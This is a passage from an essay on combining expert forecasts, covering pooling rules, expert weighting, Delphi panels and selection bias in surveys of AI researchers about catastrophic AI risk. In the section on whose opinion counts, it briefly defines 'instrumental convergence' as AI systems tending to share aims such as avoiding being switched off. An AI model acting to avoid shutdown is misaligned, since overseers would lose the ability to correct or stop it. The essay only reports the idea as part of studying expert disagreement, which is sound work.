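The figure for a panel of a hundred would be 0.82. The funder's final estimate would typically be off by 0.83 with one expert, 0.69 with five and 0.64 with a hundred, so most of the benefit comes from the first few people.

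### What five people reveal about their field

Suppose the five specialists put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. If the funder picked them at random from a large field, each had an even chance of being above or below the field's median. The chance that all five fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The range from the lowest answer to the highest therefore contains the field's median about 94% of the time, however the field's opinions are distributed.

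But the five answers range from 0.5% to 60%, and a grant could be 120 times as valuable at one end as at the other. The range of the middle three, 1% to 10%, is more useful but contains the median only about 62% of the time. Both probabilities also assume that the panel was chosen at random, which is rare in practice. And they concern what the field believes, which may be wrong. Surveying every specialist wouldn't remove an error they all share.

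She can also use the spread of the answers to judge how accurate the experts are. In log-odds, the five answers have a standard deviation of about 2.3. If each expert's typical error were 1 and half of its variance were shared, the standard deviation would be about 0.7. So these experts are much less accurate than she assumed. Even if they share no errors, a typical error of 2.3 each gives their average a typical error of about 1, which is what she assumed for the researcher alone. If she still thinks her own typical error is 1.5, the panel's weight drops from 0.79 to 0.68. She should also ask why she would be more accurate than people who study the subject full time.

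### Three ways to combine the answers

She still needs one number from the panel. The table shows what three common rules give, and what happens if one person is missing.

| Rule | All five | Without the 60% | Without the 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 14.7% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Median | 2% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.3% | 1.8% | 7.1% |

The last rule averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. The three rules give results that differ by a factor of seven because each is based on a different assumption about why the experts disagree.

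The mean is right if exactly one of several possibilities holds and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, illustrate this with an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance for the American one, and the question is equally likely to be about either, the answer is 55%. Averaging the panel's probabilities treats the five specialists as describing five equally likely worlds, one of which is ours. The specialist who said 60% then contributes 12 of the mean's 14.7 percentage points, because averaging gives his world a one-in-five chance of being ours.

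The geometric mean of the odds suits people who have all looked at roughly the same evidence and read it with some error. Tammet and colleagues note that it is exactly right if the reports repeat the same evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the strength of each expert's evidence. That paper opens with three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean of those is 35% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 31%, so the choice of rule hardly matters when no estimate is extreme.

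If the specialist at 0.5% had said one in a million instead, the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 4.3% to 0.8%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 14.6%. So a single reckless claim of near-impossibility can dominate the geometric mean, just as a single high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean.

The median doesn't depend on how far away the extreme answers are. That protects the funder from a crank or a typing error, but it also means losing whatever the person at 60% knows. The median of a small panel can also be unstable, and removing the lowest answer from this one triples it.

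Forecasters disagree about which averaging rule should be the default. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, considers someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. Averaging the log-odds, which the post describes as a popular answer, gives about 3.2%, while averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The post favours averaging the probabilities, which seems right if "which to trust" means that one expert is correct and the other isn't. If both are somewhat wrong, averaging the log-odds makes more sense.

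When there are only two estimates, people who bet at even odds can ignore this dispute, because Tammet and colleagues prove that the mean, the geometric mean of the odds and the product of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%. But a funder might well expand her AI budget at any risk above 10%, in which case she would expand it if she used the mean but not if she used either of the other two rules.

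I expect the experts on this panel have read much of the same material, so the geometric mean of their odds is a reasonable central figure. But the specialist who said 60% may understand something the others have missed, so the forecaster should calculate the arithmetic mean too. With a weight of 0.68 on the panel, her 5% becomes 4.5% using the geometric mean and about 11% using the arithmetic mean. Spending an hour finding out why that specialist said 60% would probably do more to resolve the difference than recruiting several more people.

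### When to push the answer away from 50%

Forecasters sometimes *extremise* a pooled estimate, which means multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1 to move it away from 50%. Suppose five people all start at 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each ends up at 70%. Averaging gives 70%, but multiplying their odds, as with the two bankruptcy analysts, gives 69 to 1, or almost 99%. The right log-odds multiplier here is 5, but it would be 1 if all five had read the same article.

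Real panels usually fall somewhere in between. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) analyses a model in which forecasters have partly different information. In that model, extremising a pooled forecast slightly, by moving it away from 50%, is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

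Overconfidence is a reason to push the average forecast less toward 0% or 100%. Suppose two forecasters have separate evidence and each reports double the log-odds that their evidence justifies. Averaging halves the sum of their log-odds, which cancels the doubling, so the plain average is exactly right.

The funder should leave her panel's 4.3% alone, because extremising it would be risky. A multiplier of 1.5 would lower it to 0.9% if the specialists started at 50%, but raise it to 8.5% if they started at 1%. She doesn't know where they started or how much of their evidence is separate. Unlike tournament organisers, she also doesn't have thousands of scored forecasts from which to estimate a good multiplier.

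### Weighting experts by test questions

All these rules treat the five specialists as equally good. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the 1980s, which he calls the Classical Model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Analysts have used it to study volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes the questions of interest and usually ten or so test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst knows them or soon will. One test question in a study of food poisoning was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.
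2. For each question, every expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the low one, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
3. The analyst scores each expert's *statistical accuracy*. About one answer in ten should fall outside the expert's low and high figures. If seven out of ten do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because an accurate expert would do that badly about once in 110,000 tries. The score is a probability of this kind, based on how often the truth falls into each of the four intervals that the three figures create.
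4. The analyst scores how informative the expert is, which rewards narrow ranges. Otherwise an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ones.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined panel scores best on the test questions.
6. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions of interest.

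The last step should average the distributions, not the figures. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging their low and high figures gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions keeps most of the probability on the two ranges they gave.

Experts differ widely in how well they do on the test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. To check whether the differences were just luck, they shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies,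 compared with the two or three expected if luck explained all the differences.

Showing that the weights improve forecasts is harder, because the answers to the questions of interest rarely become known. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the test questions and check them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about one time in a thousand. In the later set of 49 studies, Cooke's weights did better in 42.

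Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time from 14 studies and predicted it from the remaining questions. Cooke's weights did better in nine of the studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is unfair to the method. For example, if one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads exactly half the time, the two deserve equal weight and together give tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the panel's probability for tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests the panel on that toss. This is a good objection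 to the earlier tests, but Cooke helped write both of the more favourable papers, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights because their ranges were narrower. Their statistical accuracy was slightly lower, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 earlier studies, they were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ranges that miss the true value could reasonably prefer equal weights.

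Weights can also be unstable within a single study. One panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Seven of the experts could each get no weight or all of it, depending on which 13 of the questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for ranges. In the same paper, a plain average of the experts' middle figures had errors 1.65 times as large as those of Cooke's best weighting, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted average of their full distributions. So most of the improvement was available without test questions.

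The funder could use Cooke's method to forecast what AI systems will be able to do in two years, because she can find similar test questions. But skill at such forecasts is only modest evidence of skill at predicting catastrophe, so equal weights are a safer default for predicting it.

### Letting the panel revise its answers

The *Delphi method*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They answer anonymously and give their reasons. An organiser sends everyone a summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the summary gives someone who missed an important fact a chance to correct the mistake.

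Discussion also makes the experts' answers more alike. Suppose it raises the correlation between the five specialists' errors from 0.5 to 0.8. If it also cuts each person's typical error from 1 to 0.8, the typical error of their average falls slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. If it cuts each person's error only to 0.9, the error of the average rises to 0.82. So the funder shouldn't treat agreement in the final round as a sign of accuracy. She should keep the first-round answers, because the 94% calculation applies only to independent answers.

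### Seven forecasters and four non-experts

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the probability that such minds will exist by 2040 and guessed their own group's median answer.

| Group | People | Median answer | Average guess of the group's median |
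|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers, scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

The forecasters' median of 15% comes from only seven people, so it is weak evidence that good forecasters are sceptical about digital minds or that specialists get carried away. If only 30% of all professional forecasters would say 15% or less, the profession's median would be above 15%, but a random group of seven would still have a median of 15% or less about one time in eight. The forecasters expected their group's median to be twice as high as it was. Caviola and Saad say that the size of the two smallest groups limited their ability to run statistical tests.

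Even a reliable gap between the groups wouldn't show which group is right. The survey didn't score anyone's past forecasts. There is also no agreed test for subjective experience, so people may still disagree about the answer in 2040.

We can learn even less from the four non-experts. Their median is the midpoint between two people's answers, so another four could easily have produced a very different one. It also isn't an estimate of public opinion, because the authors recruited participants largely through research groups and professional contacts and describe these four as having a strong understanding of the subject. The similarity between the non-experts' median and the philosophers' doesn't show that expertise makes no difference.

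The median of all 67 answers is 40%. It is steadier than any of the group medians, but if the participants' errors correlate at 0.5, the whole survey gives only about as much information as two independent opinions. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

The panel's small size matters less for the participants' written reasons, because the strength of an argument doesn't depend on how many people gave it. For example, many participants pointed out that a catastrophe might prevent anyone from creating digital minds. Two people could therefore agree about the technology and still give different probabilities for 2040. A funder who hadn't thought of this would learn from it even if only one participant had mentioned it.

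### When an independent assessment adds more

At some point, the funder would learn more by studying the question herself than by asking another specialist. If a panel of five has typical errors of 1 and those errors have correlations of 0.5, adding a sixth specialist of the same kind would raise the effective number of experts only from 1.67 to 1.71 and cut the typical error of the average only from 0.775 to 0.764. Clemen and Winkler found that the value of additional sources can fall quickly when their errors are correlated.

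If her errors were unrelated to the panel's, her assessment would reduce the combined error more than the sixth specialist's would, as long as her typical error was less than about 4.6 times that of a single specialist. With a typical error of 1.5, she would bring the combined error down to 0.69.

But she has probably read some of the same papers as the panel, so her errors will be partly correlated with theirs. If her typical error is 1.5, her assessment adds more than a sixth specialist would only if the correlation between her errors and each panel member's is below about 0.28. At 0.4 it adds nothing. With the researcher alone, her assessment added something until the correlation reached 0.67. The limit is lower with the panel because averaging has already removed many of the mistakes that her view could have helped to cancel.

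She can keep the correlation low by writing down her estimate before she sees the panel's answers and by using evidence the specialists have probably neglected. If everyone on the panel is a computer scientist, for example, she might study how governments have responded to earlier dangerous technologies. Reading the specialists' favourite papers more carefully would reduce her errors, but it could also make the remaining ones more like theirs.

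Her own assessment is less valuable if the panel is small and varied. For example, she may have heard from only two experts, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. If her own typical error is 1.5, a third expert like them would add more than she could.

She could also look for a sixth expert with a very different background. If that person is as accurate as each of the other five but makes mistakes unrelated to theirs, the combined error falls to 0.61. Adding more specialists like the first five could not bring it below 0.71.

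## When a panel does not represent its field

Instead of a small panel, the funder could use a survey that thousands of AI researchers have answered. With that many answers, luck hardly affects the average. But the average only describes the researchers who answered, and they may think differently from those who didn't.

### Why a bigger survey can be just as wrong

Suppose a fifth of the researchers in a field put some risk at 30% and the rest put it at 2%. The field's average is

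0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

Someone emails a survey to all the researchers. The worried ones care more about the subject, so 40% of them answer, compared with 10% of the others. Out of every 1,000 researchers, 80 of the 200 worried ones answer, and so do 80 of the 800 others. The average of their answers is 16%, more than twice the true figure. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion caused when the people heard from differ systematically from the rest.

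If the field were twenty times as large, the survey would get 3,200 answers instead of 160, but their average would still be 16%. The usual margin of error would shrink from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.5, so the result would look more trustworthy without being more accurate. The funder would do slightly better by picking two researchers at random, as long as both answered. The average of their estimates would typically miss the field's average by 7.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the 3,200 volunteers.

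Reminders may not help either. If they double both response rates, to 80% and 20%, the average stays at 16%, because it depends on the ratio between the rates. But if they raise the rate only among the unworried researchers, from 10% to 30%, the average falls to 9%.

If 40% of the experts who are worried about a risk reply to a survey and 10% of the others do, anyone who knew these rates could correct the result exactly by counting each worried answer 2.5 times and each other answer 10 times. But calculating the rates requires knowing the opinions of people who never replied. Survey organisers can usually correct only for things they can look up, such as sex, country or employer, and this helps only if those things are correlated with opinions about the risk.

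### What the people who didn't answer might think

Suppose 15% of a field answers a survey and half of them agree with some statement. Then at least 7.5% of the field agrees. The other 85% might all disagree or all agree, so the true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. If R is the response rate and a is the share of respondents who agree, the limits are

R × a ≤ true share ≤ R × a + (1 − R)

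The gap between the limits is 1 − R, no matter how many people the survey reached. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should start from worst-case bounds like these and then state the assumptions they use to narrow them.

The funder can assume a limit on how much people's opinions affect whether they answer. If people who agree are twice as likely to answer as people who disagree, the true share who agree is 33%. If they are half as likely, it is 67%. So if she is confident that neither side is more than twice as likely to answer as the other, she can narrow the range from 7.5–92.5% to 33–67%. She can then look for evidence about that ratio instead of arguing about whether 15% is a good response rate.

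### Entering the field, being invited and answering

People's views can affect whether they enter a field, so a survey of the field can miss those who chose other work. Imagine 1,000 computer science students, of whom 100 put the risk from AI at 30% and 900 put it at 2%. A fifth of the worried students go into AI safety research, compared with 1% of the others. The safety field then has 20 worried members and 9 unworried ones, with an average estimate of 21%. The average among the other 971 students is about 4%. This gap comes only from who entered the field, since the students formed their estimates before studying AI risk. An outsider who saw only the two averages might conclude that studying the risk makes people more worried.

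AI safety researchers may well have joined the field because they were already worried about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world of nonprofits that primarily fear existential risks. Such researchers would probably be worried whether the risk was high or low, so their worry is weaker evidence of high risk than it would be if they had chosen the subject for another reason. It is still some evidence, because they have had years to discover that they were wrong.

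People who build AI have reasons to discount the risk besides their salaries. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to take a job developing it, and someone who already has the job may not want to believe their work is reckless.

But some people join AI companies because they are worried. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. The results of a survey of "AI developers" could therefore vary widely depending on how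 many safety staff it reached.

The funder shouldn't use these interviews to estimate what employees in general believe. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented. It had also released only 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. The interviews are still useful for learning the reasons people give for their views.

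Researchers who invite experts more systematically also have to decide who counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi panel of 272 people. The organisers recruited from a database they had compiled, participants' nominations of colleagues, self-nominations and professional networks. They could track 826 invitations from the first two sources, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so came from the last two, where nobody knows how many people declined. People also tend to nominate colleagues they respect, who may well share their opinions.

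A few employers can visibly shift the results of a small survey. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people. In a discussion of it, one reader said they had correctly predicted that staff at MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, would give much higher estimates than everyone else. The average therefore depends partly on how many MIRI employees the organiser invited.

Large surveys disagree too. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of its AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that only 33% of the AI practitioners in its own survey viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. The choice of experts doesn't explain the whole gap, because the general public was also less positive in the later survey (10%, compared with 17% in Pew's). If the same cause lowered the experts' answers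 by as much as the public's, measured in log-odds, Pew's 56% would become about 41%. That would leave eight points to attribute to the choice of experts, though the two public samples may also have differed.

People who choose to attend an event can be even more unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50% before the event began. The median for AI researchers on a similar question in 2023 was 5%. People who give up an evening to hear about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who stay at home, though the paper mentions several other possible reasons for the difference, including changes to the question and two years of progress in AI.

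### The AI Impacts surveys

The 5% comes from surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the last two, it tried to contact everyone who had recently published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. This meant it didn't have to decide who is an expert on AI risk or depend on people recommending their friends.

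AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was 16.2%.

In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly argued that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, addresses this objection at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

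She points out that the response rate was normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, with about 10% expected for invitation lists as long as hers. A normal rate is a defense of her competence, but it doesn't make the answers representative, because a given response rate produces the same worst-case bounds whether or not it is typical.

Grace's evidence about who answered is more helpful. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid people, often $50, so that those with little interest in the subject had some reason to take part. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. She calculates that even if the least worried 5% had dropped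 out and another 5% had skipped the question, the true median would still be 5%.

She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. This seems to be her best evidence, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of interest in it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject, so members of the AI safety community were probably a small part of the sample.

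The mean is easier to distort than the median. Suppose the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest gave an average of 50%, and none of them would have answered if they had been less worried. Without them, the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 12%.

Some groups answered the survey less often than others. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the survey's estimate.

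Grace admits that some bias remains. In 2024 she gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent effects they thought such surveys would have, like drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of current problems. Twelve answers from a list of almost 20,000 people are too few to show how common that attitude is.

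### The round published in 2026

AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, reports that the group invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, or about 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

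On the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If that share had been two points lower, the combined median would have been below 10%. Some of the change may also come from a different mix of respondents, because the response rate was lower.

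With a 10% response rate, the share of the field who put the risk at 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. But the extremes would require very different response rates between people who hold this view and everyone else. If only a tenth of the field held it, about 53% of that group must have answered the survey, compared with fewer than 6% of other researchers, which is hard to believe if the invitation didn't mention risk. If people with this view were twice as likely to answer as other researchers, their true share would be 34%. So the field's median could well be below 10%, but a large minority would still take the risk seriously.

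The respondents also disagree widely with each other. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. The funder's 5% is therefore an ordinary answer among AI researchers, while the researcher's 50% is in the top quarter. She should be wary of treating him as a spokesman for AI research, though being closer to the typical answer doesn't make her estimate more accurate.

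Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used. It isn't obvious which way this skews the result, since those companies employ both safety researchers and people with reasons to discount the risk.

The answers were also almost two years old when AI Impacts published them, and AI had advanced a lot by then. The news site Cybernews ran a newer poll of 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), almost 40% of them wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine points, so the two polls don't show that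 opinion has changed.

### How the question changes the answer

Even a representative survey can mislead if small changes in wording lead to very different answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents when they expect *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job.

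| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap between the answers can't come from who chose to respond. The gap is also much larger than the change between 2016 and 2024, when the date for every task moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differing definitions may explain part of it. Perhaps some respondents thought of jobs such as priest, where people may always want a human.

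Headlines usually give only the earlier date. AI Impacts admitted in *2022 AI expert survey results*, which announced its second round, that its headline figure left out the question about occupations, which had produced much later dates in 2016. A funder who needs to know whether a ten-year research programme will finish in time should look at both dates. She shouldn't put much faith in either, because people with a settled view of when AI will be able to replace them wouldn't change it by half a century in response to different wording.

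The answers about extinction varied less. In 2023 AI Impacts used three versions of the question: one with no time limit, one covering only the next hundred years, and one specifically about people being unable to control AI. The medians were all 5% or 10%. This consistency is a little suspicious, because the chance over all time ought to be higher than the chance within a century. Many people may type 5% or 10% when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

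Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the worry it is meant to measure. Grace mentions another experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would type 0% or 1% into a survey, not 5%, and that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result. Both points are fair, but the experiment suggests that many people don't have a stable number in mind before they are asked for one.

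It also matters what people think they are predicting. Grace says that "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" may cover much of what worries respondents, so reporters shouldn't describe the result as the risk of extinction. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern (the response rate was 4%). Both results could be right, because a researcher who puts the risk at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

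### A panel chosen on purpose

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, chose its experts more deliberately. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and planned to question the same people every month for three years. Its launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says that little earlier work had systematically mapped the full range of views among experts and the public.

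The panel had 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute looked for people at the top of their fields, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Of the computer scientists, 41 were professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions.

Policy specialists make up 35% of this panel because the institute recruited that many, and the figure doesn't reflect any natural population of experts. Changing the mix of professions would probably change the results only slightly, because the institute found few differences between the four groups' forecasts. When it compared them in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance alone. However, groups of about 70 people are too small to reveal modest differences.

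These comparisons can't show whether the economists who joined resemble those who declined. A busy economist who thinks AI is overhyped may not want to answer questions about it every month until 2028. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute can make up for this by scoring the same people's forecasts as events unfold and later giving more weight to those who did well.

LEAP's first results also contained a mistake in wording. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked its experts what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

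A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that these aren't the same thing. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the forecaster's probability that the candidate will win may be 80% or 90%. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 70% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 3% to choose that scenario anyway. Her answer should be

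0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3% = 23%

Another expert would also answer 23% if he were certain that rapid progress wouldn't happen but expected 23% of his colleagues to say that it had.

The reader had also complained that people were choosing the closest of three scenarios, so even a vote for the rapid one wouldn't mean that everything in it had come true. The blogger titotal explained in detail how votes had been confused with probabilities. In November 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

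The institute sensibly asked the question this way because votes are easy to count, while nobody can objectively measure whether the world in 2030 "matches" a story about rapid progress. But this makes the right answer depend on who is on the panel. If the institute had recruited more sceptics, fewer people would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, even though AI would have developed in the same way.

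### The arguments are selected too

Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that ignoring everyone's numbers and reading the arguments oneself doesn't avoid the problem. He said a small group of intelligent people had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, but no comparable group had put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. The funder could therefore read everything available, judge it fairly, and still end up too worried.

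For example, suppose there are ten good arguments to be found on each side, and each would multiply or divide the odds of catastrophe by 1.5. If people had found all twenty, the arguments would cancel out. But worried researchers have found eight of theirs, while the less motivated sceptics have found three. The five extra arguments would move a fair-minded reader from 2% to about 13%.

The economist Philip Trammell described a related problem in *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* Suppose an argument has three steps, and half of the people who reach each step find it convincing. The others lose interest and stop. Of every 1,000 people who start, 125 finish convinced. Those 125 can truthfully say that nearly everyone who has studied the whole argument accepts it, but only because everyone who rejected part of it stopped studying it.

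Sempere's description of the imbalance is less accurate now than it was in 2023. Sceptics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since written detailed accounts of why AI may be a fairly normal technology, and AI companies have plenty of money to spend on reassuring arguments. His point also matters less for arguments that readers can check themselves, because they can find a flaw in a proof however many people wanted it to succeed. The funder can't check most arguments about AI this way, so she could pay a capable sceptic to spend a few months building the best case that the risk is very low. If that case still looks weak, she will have better grounds for worrying.

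### Whose opinion should the panel represent?

People disagree about whether to ask AI researchers in general about the risk from AI or only those who have studied it. In a survey of all AI researchers, it is clear who should be included, and nobody is included because they worry about catastrophe. The respondents also understand how the technology works. Grace argues that such a survey is valuable even if its forecasts are unreliable, because it showed that people had been wrong to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk.

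A researcher can publish a paper on image recognition without thinking about whether people could lose control of AI. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some aims, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is basic to the case for worrying about AI. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

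If a volcano might erupt, we ask volcanologists, not geologists in general. By the same reasoning, the funder should mainly ask people who have studied the risk from AI. Field's results seem to support this, because the experts least familiar with ideas like instrumental convergence were also the least concerned. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments.

However, people could also have learned these ideas because they were already worried. Many AI safety researchers seem to have chosen their career out of fear of AI, whereas volcanologists rarely choose theirs out of fear of one particular volcano. Since Field questioned his experts only once, his survey can't show whether they were worried before they learned these ideas or after.

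The AI Impacts results suggest that thinking about the subject may not raise people's estimates much. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had thought less. Field's measure of familiarity may partly reflect exposure to the AI safety community's opinions, because people usually learn terms like "instrumental convergence" from that community.

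The funder should therefore use the broad survey to find out whether AI researchers regard catastrophe as a real possibility. To estimate how large the risk is, she should give more weight to the specialists because of their knowledge, but correct for how they came to be specialists.

In the example of the 1,000 students, the average estimate before anyone chose a career was 4.8%, and the average among those who went into AI safety was 21%. Suppose specialists in a real field also averaged 21%, but nobody knew how much of the gap from 4.8% came from selection rather than from what they had learned since. The funder should use 4.8% if the gap came entirely from selection, and 21% if it came entirely from learning. If she thinks each accounts for half of the gap in log-odds, she would use about 10%.

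She could make a better guess by finding people who had to study AI risk whether or not it worried them, such as a civil servant assigned to write a report on it or an academic paid to review the arguments. If most of them raised their estimates from around 5% to near 20%, the specialists have probably learned something. If their estimates didn't change, the specialists' higher estimates mostly reflect who joined the field.

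## When forecasters repeat one another's estimates

Specialists talk to one another, so the estimate one gives a funder may already reflect another's opinion. If the funder hears from both, she may count that opinion twice.

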